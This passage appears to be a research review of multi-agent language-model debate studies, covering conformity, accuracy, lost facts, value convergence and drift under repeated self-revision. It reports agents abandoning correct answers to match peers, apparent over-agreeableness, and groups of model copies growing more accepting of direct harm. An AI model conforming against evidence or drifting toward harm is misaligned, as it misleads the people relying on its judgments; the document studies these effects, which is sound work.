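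Being right gave the dissenter little advantage in two of the three models. When Qwen groups ended in unanimous agreement, they had settled on the dissenter's answer in 24 percent of the cases where the final answer was correct and 24 percent of those where it was wrong. The figures were 18 and 16 percent for Gemma. For Llama they were 36 and 20 percent, which is some sign that correct dissenters did better.

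After twelve rounds of debate, 94 to 99 percent of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent under reflection. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the initial majority vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, while the 0.5-point gain for Llama was inconclusive. But those three rounds also produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than reflection did. For Qwen, the increase in unanimity was largest on moral trade-offs, at 37 points, and close to zero on clear moral norms, where the agents already agreed.

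The paper also estimates how many independent voters a group is worth, using the formula

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question. If their errors are unrelated, n is 3, and if they always succeed or fail together, it is 1. On the questions that had divided the agents at the start, n was 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. Someone who treated the three final answers as three opinions would therefore be counting roughly one opinion three times.

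### How much convergence needs peers

The two studies seem to conflict. In Shu's panels, four fifths of the convergence happened without peers, whereas only about a third of the split groups in *Who Convinced Whom* agreed without them.

Part of the gap arises because the 36 percent covers only groups that disagreed at the start. Over all 600 questions, Qwen groups reached 99.3 percent unanimity under debate and 83.6 percent under reflection, and Shu's panels also reached 83.6 percent without peers. Of Shu's panels that were split at the start, at least 71 percent became unanimous without peers. That is still about twice 36 percent, so the studies must also differ in some other way.

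The results may differ because the disagreement had different sources. The groups of three were copies of one model at temperature 1.0, so they disagreed largely because of random sampling, and another random draw can bring the disagreement back. Shu's judges were different models at temperature 0. They also had only two possible verdicts, so a judge in the minority could only switch to the majority's verdict, while an agent with several options can change its answer without joining the majority. Shu's loss of contested programs probably also made convergence look easier.

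The instructions differed as well. Shu explicitly asked for a careful second look, whereas the reflection prompt was the debate prompt with the other responses removed. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents changed 8.8 percent of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider. Since neither study varied these features one at a time, we can't say how much each contributes.

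The studies also differ on how much peers' reasoning matters. When *Who Convinced Whom* separated peers' messages into answer and reasoning, the reasoning shifted Qwen's preference more than twice as much as the answer alone. In Shu's panels, reasoning added little once the judges had seen the verdicts. Both results can be true because reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports. An agent can also respond to reasoning without much deliberation. In the cases where Qwen changed its answer during debate, it already chose its eventual answer 65.4 percent of the time when researchers forced a choice before it had written any reasoning of its own, compared with 22.3 percent under reflection.

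### Sorting changed answers by cause

In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues gave five GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They kept the 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under the three conditions described earlier.

| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
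|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already when alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Stable alone, but adopted a peer's choice without reasoning | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading a peer's reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Agents changed 37 percent of their answers without any peers. Of the answers they kept when alone, they switched 29.3 percent to match a peer's after seeing only the peer's choice, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. These switches corrected slightly more answers than they made wrong.

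The 487 changes that look most like persuasion had worse results, with 166 new errors and 146 corrections. In a moral debate, with no answer key to check against, it would be easy to count them all as improvements.

In another test, Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer from one peer, using questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4 percent of the time when it came alone, 87.0 percent when it came with a plausible but wrong explanation, and 78.2 percent when it came with general text that didn't help solve the question. The same general text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer, so not all models share this weakness.

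Debating with peers did not improve the group's decisions overall. Majority-vote accuracy was 77.35 percent whether agents reconsidered alone or debated with full reasoning. This fits Choi and colleagues' theorem that debate doesn't improve beliefs on average.

The shares would be different for other models. When alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. Without a control for reconsideration, researchers studying Qwen3-Plus could therefore mistake much of its instability for conformity. A changed answer may not even reflect a changed view. In an experiment in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), agents that yielded to a wrong majority still internally represented the premise behind their original answer.

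### When debate lowers accuracy

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports the clearest losses from debate. The study tested ten groups of three agents, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On questions about everyday knowledge, two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in all ten groups, though some of the drops were too small to mean much. On questions from 57 academic and professional fields, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent in the group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. On school mathematics, accuracy rose in six of the ten groups.

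In most groups, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. One question was what else a concert hall can serve as. GPT-4o-mini correctly chose "theater", then switched to "university building" because another agent had stressed how versatile concert halls are. Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too agreeable, but they didn't test this.

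Counting answer changes can make agents look more gullible than they are. An agent that starts out right on most questions has more chances to switch to a wrong answer than to correct one, and a wrong agent can't adopt a correct answer that no peer offers. Hao and colleagues adjusted for both problems by comparing agents whose answers had equal support among their peers, and by including wrong agents only if at least one peer was right. After seeing only their peers' choices, wrong agents switched to the correct answer 33 percent of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong one 24 percent of the time. A correct answer therefore had a modest advantage once an agent in the group had proposed it.

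### When a correct minority wins

That advantage rarely lets a single agent overturn a united majority. Hao and colleagues showed four constructed peer choices to agents that had a wrong answer, and varied how many of the choices were correct. When none were correct, 5.6 percent of the agents ended up right. The share rose to 14.0 percent with one correct peer against three that agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2 percent with two correct peers and 89.2 percent with three.

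A lone dissenter can still help others resist a wrong majority. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that four wrong peers made 23 models abandon an average of 22.8 percent of their correct answers on a general knowledge test. With one correct dissenter among the peers, the average was 15.3 percent. The reduction came from what the dissenter said, not just from the peers no longer being unanimous.

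Model size affects how often an agent gives up a correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), an agent with the right answer faced seven peers. Large models conformed to the wrong answer 7.1 percent of the time without an ally, and less with each ally added. Small models conformed 27.8 percent of the time without an ally and 29.2 percent with one. Their rate fell to 3.5 percent only with four allies, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority.

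In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), stronger models also corrected wrong majorities more often. Three agents each solved a logic puzzle about players who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The agents then debated the puzzle one player at a time and could revise their answers. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up right 34.4 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0 percent with GPT-5 mini and 3.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

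These reversals were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change, especially on the harder puzzles. Agents also kept a correct minority answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one. The share of four-player puzzles that groups solved rose from 17 to 69 percent, and that of eight-player puzzles from 3 to 36 percent. Some of this gain may have come from a second attempt at the puzzle, since Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents reconsidered alone, or from GPT-5, which broke ties in the final vote. But a minority has an advantage in logic puzzles that it lacks in the case of the house, because anyone who doubts its answer can check it against the players' statements.

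The largest body of evidence in favor of debate comes from El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*. They ran 6,400 groups of 32 agents on mathematics problems for eight rounds and gave each agent the worked solution to a different problem, so that expertise varied. In all four models, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. On political statements, which have no correct answer, group opinion tended to drift in one direction. El and colleagues fitted a model of social influence to the debates and concluded that agents with the correct answer influence others more strongly.

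Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalyzed these debates and explained the results differently. Messages for the correct answer had about the same influence as messages for the wrong one. The correct answer had an advantage because the agents' own leanings favored it, apart from any messages. If this is right, correct minorities won largely because the model's prior favored their answer, and a minority value that the model doesn't already favor would not have that advantage.

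Fukushima also ran new debates in which 32 agents judged claims about climate change. Fukushima assigned the starting answers because, when agents choose their own, easier questions produce both more correct agents at the start and more correct groups at the end. With Llama 3.1 8B, the correct side won only 28 to 45 percent of debates even when 24 of the 32 agents started out correct. The claims were false, and this model tended to affirm claims regardless of what they asserted. When Fukushima reworded the claims to assert the opposite, the groups again converged on affirming them, which was now the right answer.

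Groups of Qwen3 8B agents had a tipping point that depended on the claim. On one claim, all groups that started with at least 37.5 percent correct agents ended up correct, and some that started with 12.5 percent did too. On another, groups needed about 70 percent of their agents to start out correct. Fukushima predicted most of these tipping points by measuring a single agent's leaning before it read any messages and its response to messages from others.

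Llama 3.1 8B tends to affirm claims. A model with this tendency might decide the case of the house differently depending on whether the statement under debate is "he should keep the promise" or "he should sell the house". Fukushima did not detect the tendency in single agents running the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but did not test that model in groups.

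## Debate experiments on moral and political questions

Moral and political questions have no agreed correct answers to score against, so researchers record which facts agents still mention after a debate, which agents change their verdicts, and which values agents cite.

### Facts that disappear on the way to agreement

Wan and colleagues used 710 ethical cases from Reddit on which readers had disagreed, each with the question "Is the author wrong?" The average case contained about twelve facts, eight of them critical, and each agent received roughly half. The study also used 1,044 news stories that GPT-5 had classified as likely to divide readers.

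All agents in a group ran the same model. Each agent first wrote a post that defended its assigned answer and mentioned all its facts. In each of three rounds, it then read other agents' posts and rewrote its own as a single paragraph. It was told to keep its facts as far as possible. Agents read either everyone's posts or only those of their neighbors in a tree or a chain. The table gives the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after the third round.

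| Model | Ethics, all connected | Ethics, tree | Ethics, chain | News, all connected | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.9 |

Before the discussion, the groups mentioned nearly all the critical facts, so the loss ranged from 21.7 percent for Qwen on ethics to 72.4 percent or slightly more for GPT-4.1 on news in the two sparser networks. GPT-4.1 may have lost more because it writes less. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to describe news articles, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

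Rewriting alone also loses facts. In a control, groups of GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's and lost 19.2 percent of the critical facts in the news stories. With full discussion, they lost 67.8 percent. Interaction therefore accounts for most of the loss, but conformity may not be the reason, because an agent that responds to several other posts in one paragraph also has less room for its own facts.

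Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, between 60.5 and 84.8 percent. These figures are harder to interpret because the measure compares an agent's original facts with all the facts it mentions later, so learning new facts counts as loss. An agent that kept its four critical facts and learned four more from others would show a 50 percent loss. The group figures in the table don't have this problem.

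The facts that survived tended to be more general. In the case of the house, "the family disagreed about the sale" might survive while the sister's plea to keep the promise disappeared. GPT-5 judged that the facts left anywhere in the group after three rounds would seriously mislead a reader in 64.5 percent of the ethical cases and 58.4 percent of the news stories.

Meanwhile the agents' positions converged. Wan and colleagues calculate stance entropy as

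H = −(p ln p + q ln q),

where p and q are the shares of agents answering yes and no. An even split gives 0.69, a seven-to-three split 0.61 and a nine-to-one split 0.33. In GPT-4.1 groups, entropy fell steadily over the rounds on both kinds of issue and in all three networks.

In one of their examples, a woman plans to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, although both have paid for a trip abroad. One agent initially considered her wrong because partners should support each other. After three rounds, it no longer called her choice wrong but still slightly preferred one last warning. It also mentioned only two of its six original facts, plus one it had learned from others. A yes-or-no count records this as a switch, even though the agent kept its original concern as a reservation.

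To test whether the model's prior explained the convergence, Wan and colleagues gave the underlying model the full background and asked for a direct answer. The group's final majority matched that answer in 58.7 to 75.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, network and type of issue. This is limited evidence for the prior, because chance alone would produce a match half the time. The direct answer also drew on the same facts that the agents had collectively received, so some matches may come from those facts rather than the prior. The comparison leaves out the group's starting majority, which might have predicted the outcome just as well.

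In a further test, Wan and colleagues used uncontroversial cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2 percent of them. Lost facts could explain these errors, but so could the stances the researchers had assigned at the start.

### Keeping disagreement without keeping the facts

Instructions can slow the convergence. Wan and colleagues told some agents to prioritize their original view and change it only in the face of overwhelming evidence. Stance entropy stayed much higher in these groups than in groups given the standard prompt or an open-minded one, but they lost nearly as many facts as the other groups.

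Mixing models helped somewhat with retaining facts, but most of the apparent benefit may come from including models that retain more facts anyway. On the news stories, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 59.8 percent of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7 percent for groups that combined three generations of GPT. The three single-model groups reported averaged 53 to 56 percent, depending on the network, and groups using only Qwen retained over 70 percent.

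### Who gives way in a dispute about blame

Assigned stances make disagreement easy to control, but they may not resemble the views a model forms itself. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) let GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash reach their own verdicts on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, selecting the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. The possible verdicts were that the poster, the other side, both or neither was at fault, or that the post contained too little information.

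In synchronous debates between two models, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1 percent of the dilemmas when it faced Claude and 0.6 percent when it faced Gemini. The other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. These percentages include debates that ended immediately because both models agreed, so they understate how often the models changed their verdicts when they disagreed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them, or 89 percent, and GPT-4.1 in six. GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed at first on 339 dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict in 282 of them, and GPT-4.1 in 31.

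A model's change of verdict did not always produce agreement. The debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached a late consensus on only 290 dilemmas, so at least 122 of Gemini's 412 changes did not lead to agreement. The models had five possible verdicts, so one could switch to a verdict that still differed from its opponent's.

A group of two has no majority to follow, and GPT-4.1's lenient view often prevailed because the model rarely changed its answer. GPT-4.1 had cleared the author in 79 to 85 percent of its first answers, compared with 51 to 56 percent for the other models. The outcome resembles that of averaging models in which one agent never changes its opinion and the others gradually adopt it.

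The roles reversed in round-robin debates, where the second model reads the first one's verdict before answering. When Claude spoke before GPT-4.1, about 90 percent of the dilemmas ended in agreement within one round, compared with 40 percent when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates each AI's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow others. Each time another model gave a verdict earlier in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose that verdict rose by a factor of 8.7. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude, so Claude was hardly affected. GPT-4.1 therefore defended a verdict it had already given but readily adopted another model's if it had not yet given one.

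Groups of three models taking turns reached consensus on nearly every dilemma. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group cleared the author in over 70 percent of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second. A minority view could thus win or lose because of the speaking order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so their results don't show how often the same dilemma would end differently by chance.

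Prompting also made GPT-4.1 more flexible. When the instructions gave more weight to consensus, it changed its verdict about five times as often when debating Claude and eighteen times as often when debating Gemini. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and Claude rose only from 90.6 to 93.8 percent, partly because models that answer at the same time can swap positions and still disagree.

### Values that spread with a verdict

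Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the explanation for each verdict with up to five values from a list of 48. Personal autonomy, consent and honest communication were more common in GPT-4.1's explanations, while those from Claude and Gemini placed more emphasis on empathy and constructive dialogue.

When Claude or Gemini changed its verdict, it often adopted GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often adopted empathy and understanding. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat these adopted values as a sign of which values are persuasive. But a model could adopt its opponent's values only when it changed its verdict, and in these debates the model that changed was nearly always GPT-4.1's opponent. Liberty values may therefore have spread because GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict rather than because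 they are especially persuasive.

The study measures the similarity of two models' explanations by dividing the number of values they share by the number of distinct values they mention in total. If each mentions five and they share three, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Average similarity rose by 30 to 60 percent in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6 to 17 percent in those that never reached consensus.

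The losing side changed its reasons as well as its final vote, but it is unclear which changed first. A model might accept a new value and then revise its verdict, or it might adopt the verdict and then look for reasons that fit. In the case of the house, an agent that switched to selling would probably start to write about the sister's health either way.

### Groups that go further than their members

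*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found that copies of one model can also move together to a position that none of them held at first, instead of one side giving way to another. In the main dilemmas, the models rate how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good, for instance by killing one person to save five, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

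Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of the model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgment, and gave private ratings afterward. All six models accepted harmful acts more readily after discussion. The effect appeared in dilemmas with direct personal harm, such as pushing someone to their death, but not in those with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

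The study measures the shift as a change in the log odds of a higher rating. The last column below shows what that shift would mean for a hypothetical model that, working alone, rates an act 5 or higher 20 percent of the time.

| Model | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Share of ratings of 5 or higher, if 20% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
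| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

For GPT-4.1, the shift was statistically significant only in groups of three.

None of the simple explanations accounts for this. Copies of one model start with the same tendencies, so averaging their ratings or copying each other at random would leave the expected rating unchanged. If the majority had dominated, ratings would probably have fallen, because the models' average solo ratings for personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 to 3.56, below the midpoint of 4. The models' prior tendencies, as measured by their solo answers, don't explain it either.

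A sample debate suggests how ratings can climb. Two agents discuss a parent who must hand over one child for deadly experiments or lose both. The first agent rates handing over a child 2. The second agrees with its analysis but stresses the coercion and gives a 3. The first then raises its rating to 4, and the second to 5. Later, an agent wonders whether the ratings "might still underestimate the complexity of the situation" and moves to 6. One agent's final private rating is 7. In each reply, the agent starts from the last rating and adds another reason to go higher. The agents repeat that the act violates fundamental rights, but this objection no longer lowers their ratings.

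One transcript can't establish the mechanism, and Keshmirian and colleagues say they don't know which features of the text cause the shift. The language did become less negative. An emotion classifier labelled 39 percent of the solo arguments as mainly expressing disgust, compared with 19 percent of the group arguments. However, the solo agents answered only once, so the comparison doesn't separate the influence of other agents from the effect of writing about the same case repeatedly. That effect could be substantial, since most of the convergence in Shu's control with programs occurred without peers.

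The analysis of motives is less convincing. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups became more impartial between people, but their table of results by model lists a negative change in impartiality for five of the six models. On dilemmas where failing to act causes the harm, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 groups became less willing to accept that harm. "More utilitarian" is therefore too broad a description, and the clearest result is that groups became more willing to accept direct harm for a larger benefit.

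For the three agents that put the promise first, such a shift would add to the pressure from the majority. If promise-keepers were the majority, the shift could even overturn that majority. But the result may not carry over, because breaking a promise to a dead father involves no direct physical harm.

### Values that never enter the debate

A minority value can also be missing from the start. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models justify their judgments of 1,618 dilemmas. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. The gap in variety was widest on the dilemmas that divided people most.

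In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) assigned values to agents by creating about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They placed each persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The personas then met in pairs to discuss topics such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age, and each had about six conversations. A memory of earlier conversations shaped the later ones.

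More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values clearly in their first two conversations. The success rate was 44.2 percent for GPT-4o, 44.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.1 percent for the small Gemma model. Only 1.9 to 6.4 percent drifted after that. Comparing the assigned values with the final ones would have made conversation look responsible for a loss that had mostly happened before it. The drift figures are probably somewhat low because they compare the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two.

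Rarity alone did not determine which views declined. The share of personas with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8 percent to between 6.6 and 13.0 percent, while some rare combinations, such as secular values with a focus on survival, became more common. The traditional, survival-oriented group grew from 10.3 percent to between 18.4 and 39.2 percent. Atif and colleagues attribute this to the models, but the topics may have contributed, since a conversation about unemployment benefits naturally turns to economic security.

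Longer descriptions of a person can make the problem worse. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and gave agents only the values, the success rate rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68.3 percent for Gemini. Instructions to argue persuasively were the most consistent predictor of failure in all three models.

### Assigned cultures and political camps

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealand identities and had them answer 223 questions from the same survey. They measured diversity as the average distance between the agents' answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The typical answers of people in the five countries scored 44.1. Groups whose agents all ran the same model scored between 20.4 and 36.1 before the agents interacted.

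In each later round, the agents saw one another's previous answers but no arguments. Diversity fell in every group tested, by an average of 1.27 points after one round, and no group returned to its starting level within five rounds. This drop is small compared with the gap of at least eight points that existed before any interaction. Part of it may reflect less random variation between samples rather than a loss of values, since that variation adds to the measured diversity and seeing other answers might reduce it. In most groups, the agents' answers also moved slightly closer to those of their assigned countries, which fits this explanation.

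Xu and colleagues' human benchmark represents each country by the most common answer to each question, so it already excludes the views of a religious or political minority within Nigeria or Brazil. An agent could match its country's benchmark perfectly and still represent only the majority there.

Models differ more when agents start in opposed political camps. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) assigned firm opposing stances to ten agents. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents remained in two camps, with final spreads of 0.75 and 0.71, and GPT-4.1's supporters became more extreme. The final spread was 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.18 for Claude Opus 5, whose agents abandoned their stances under peer pressure. Similarly, in Yang's free-text discussions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 groups converged, but Gemini groups did not.

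Models do not all drift in the same political direction, and the drift can run against the starting majority. In El and colleagues' debates on political statements, the share of GPT-4o-mini groups that leaned right rose from 30 to 37 percent after eight rounds. The share rose from 52 to 67 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 75 to 96 percent for Gemma 3n, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near 53 percent. By contrast, *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites work by Bandaru and colleagues in which debates converged on left-leaning positions even when agents had opposing identities.

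Some debate procedures instruct agents to converge. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) instructs agents with different cultural personas to identify shared values and bridge their differences. Another model then merges their responses. Agreement under such instructions is weak evidence that the agents would have converged without them.

Giving agents roles with conflicting interests can prevent consensus. In *Narration-of-Thought*, agents represented different stakeholders in scenarios designed to produce conflict. When they had to choose from a fixed list of actions, only 6 percent of debates reached full consensus after three rounds. Letting them propose new actions raised this to 9 percent. A moderator then presented a combined proposal, which no agent rejected outright, but full consensus fell to zero because each agent wanted a different change.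 A minority interest survived as a specific demand, and the agent assigned to defend it could object without rejecting the whole proposal.

### Which outcome the debates show

Averaging, majority domination, chance and the model prior leave different traces, but few of these experiments recorded enough to separate all four.

| Study | What happened | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | One stance came to dominate, often the model's direct answer | Partly the model prior; majority domination remains possible |
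| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | The less flexible model or an earlier speaker often prevailed | One model's prior, or the order of speaking |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Copies moved beyond their solo ratings | None of the four; the exchange itself created the shift |
| Atif and colleagues | Many assigned values were missing from the start | Model prior, possibly with an effect of the topics |
| Xu and colleagues | Answers became slightly more alike | Homogenization of unknown origin |
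| *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift* | Camps persisted or merged, depending on the model | Different responses to peers; the spread alone doesn't identify a winner |
| El and colleagues | Three of four models drifted right, one against its starting majority | A lean specific to the model |
| *Narration-of-Thought* | Stakeholders kept separate demands | No replacement of the minority position |

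These experiments show surprisingly little evidence of majority domination, partly because few of them set a clear minority against a clear majority. Debates between two participants have no majority, and when the participants are copies of one model, there may be no real minority view. Rerunning the debates with the majority and minority positions reversed would be a stronger test.

### How far to trust labels from a model judge

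A stance is fairly easy to label. Human annotators who read a sample of posts for Wan and colleagues identified the assigned stance 98 percent of the time. They agreed with GPT-5 about which facts were critical only 77 percent of the time, and they agreed with one another less about critical facts than about stances. Stance labels are less informative when an agent hedges, as in the passport example.

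Values are harder because the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convention. Russo and colleagues used software to sort 3,783 expressions of value into 73 groups. The groups overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.09 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct. Five human annotators then revised the groups into 60 values, and four of them proposed the same final list. That agreement makes the list usable, but "care" and "compassion" are still separate values in it. Merging them would make two agents look more alike without any change in what they wrote.

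The choice of judge also matters. Atif and colleagues tested two models as judges and found that human annotators agreed more with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-5.2. The researchers treat their percentages as approximate and rely on the overall pattern. In the debates about blame, the judge came from the same model family as one of the debaters, so it could be better at recognizing how that debater expresses values.

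The ratings that agents give themselves only partly match human judgments. Keshmirian and colleagues asked people how strongly a sample of the agents' arguments supported a utilitarian view. The correlation between these human scores and the agents' own ratings was 0.58, so the agents' ratings explained about a third of the variation in the human scores.

Comparisons between rounds are safer than absolute percentages, because a judge that always overlooks the same value makes the same mistake in each round. But they become unreliable if the agents' style changes, since agents that copy one another's phrases may receive the same labels even when they still rank the values differently. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) avoids part of this problem in debates on political and social survey questions. At each turn, an agent chooses an answer from a fixed list and separately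 reports how far it agrees with the previous speaker, so polite agreement doesn't count as a change of position.

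## Experiments in which text is revised again and again

Suppose a model writes a report on the discussion about the house, with one paragraph on the promise. Software then returns the report to the model ten times with a request to improve it. No other agent takes part, so if the paragraph disappears, it was not outvoted. Apart from random variation, either the model may have moved the text toward what it would write by default (the model prior again), or it may have shortened the text by cutting what looked least necessary.

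### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

A text is a fixed point if the model returns it unchanged when told to revise it. Some chains of revisions enter a cycle instead. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times, showing the model only the latest version each time. When the model always chose the most likely next word, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the chains took longer to repeat themselves and produced many more distinct sentences.

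An attractor is a value toward which texts move from different starting points. Suppose three reports on the house weight the promise at 90, 50 and 20. After ten revisions the weights are 42, 26 and 14, and after ten more they are about 23, 16 and 12. All three are approaching 10, the model prior in the earlier example. The highest and lowest weights began 70 points apart and are now about 11 apart, although nobody has merged the reports or shown one to the writer of another.

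Geng and colleagues also apply a standard result from information theory to such loops. If two groups of texts go through the same rewriting process, the statistical difference between the groups can't grow. Once a report defending the promise and a report attacking it have turned into the same text, later rounds can't restore the difference between them. The result doesn't imply that the two reports must become the same, because a process can have several separate end points.

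### Ten revisions of a scientific abstract

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference, ten times each. In every round, they prompted it to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving all claims, methods, results and numbers. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn each version into the next and divided that count by the length of the longer version.

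At temperature zero, this measure fell from 5.9 percent in the first revision to 0.03 percent in the tenth. Every abstract reached a fixed point, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, 94 percent did so, and the average change per round closely followed the curve

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.007.

The first term shrinks by about 60 percent per round. The second is a floor of small edits that continue because of random sampling.

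To check whether the meaning survived, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and last revision of ten abstracts. It gave all versions full marks for technical accuracy and preferred the last version every time. This is good evidence that repeated revision can improve style without changing content, at least when each prompt tells the model to preserve the content. But a moral position is a harder test than a technical result, because the model may favor a particular position. The edit measure would also be a poor way to detect changes in meaning, because deleting the word "not" changes only a few characters.

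Even if a chain of revisions settles, different drafts may not end up alike. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) make this point about the same curve in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*. As a direct test, they propose refining several different drafts and measuring whether the distances between them shrink.

### The telephone game

An earlier experiment did start from different texts. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from psychology in which people pass a story along a chain. They passed each of 20 human-written texts through a chain of 50 copies of a model, and did this five times per text for each of six models. Each copy received only the previous copy's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty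 and length.

To find the attractor for each property, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If another 50 steps have the same effect, the same line can be applied to the final value. When this is repeated and the slope s is between −1 and 1, the value approaches the attractor at I / (1 − s), where I is the intercept. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|, so at a strength of 1 the starting value has no effect on the final value. For the three reports on the house, the line is 6 + 0.4 × initial value, which puts the attractor at 6/0.6 = 10 with a strength of 0.6. Yang's test for the model prior in groups uses the same kind of line.

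Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly converged near zero. Positivity changed little when models only rephrased, but more under the freer instructions. In general, attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The result of a single step did not reliably predict the rest of the chain. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but by the ninth step its text was more toxic.

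The toxicity result matters for any minority that states its case angrily. Revision may remove the insults from its complaint and keep the demand, or remove both, and none of the four scores can distinguish these outcomes. Perez and colleagues didn't measure stance, though they could have fitted the same line to it.

An older theory about chains of learners predicts that such texts should drift toward what the learners already expect and away from the evidence. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) recounts that this happens when each learner sees only the previous learner's output. Perez and colleagues prefer not to assume that language models have expectations as people do, so they use "attractor" only to describe where the texts end up.

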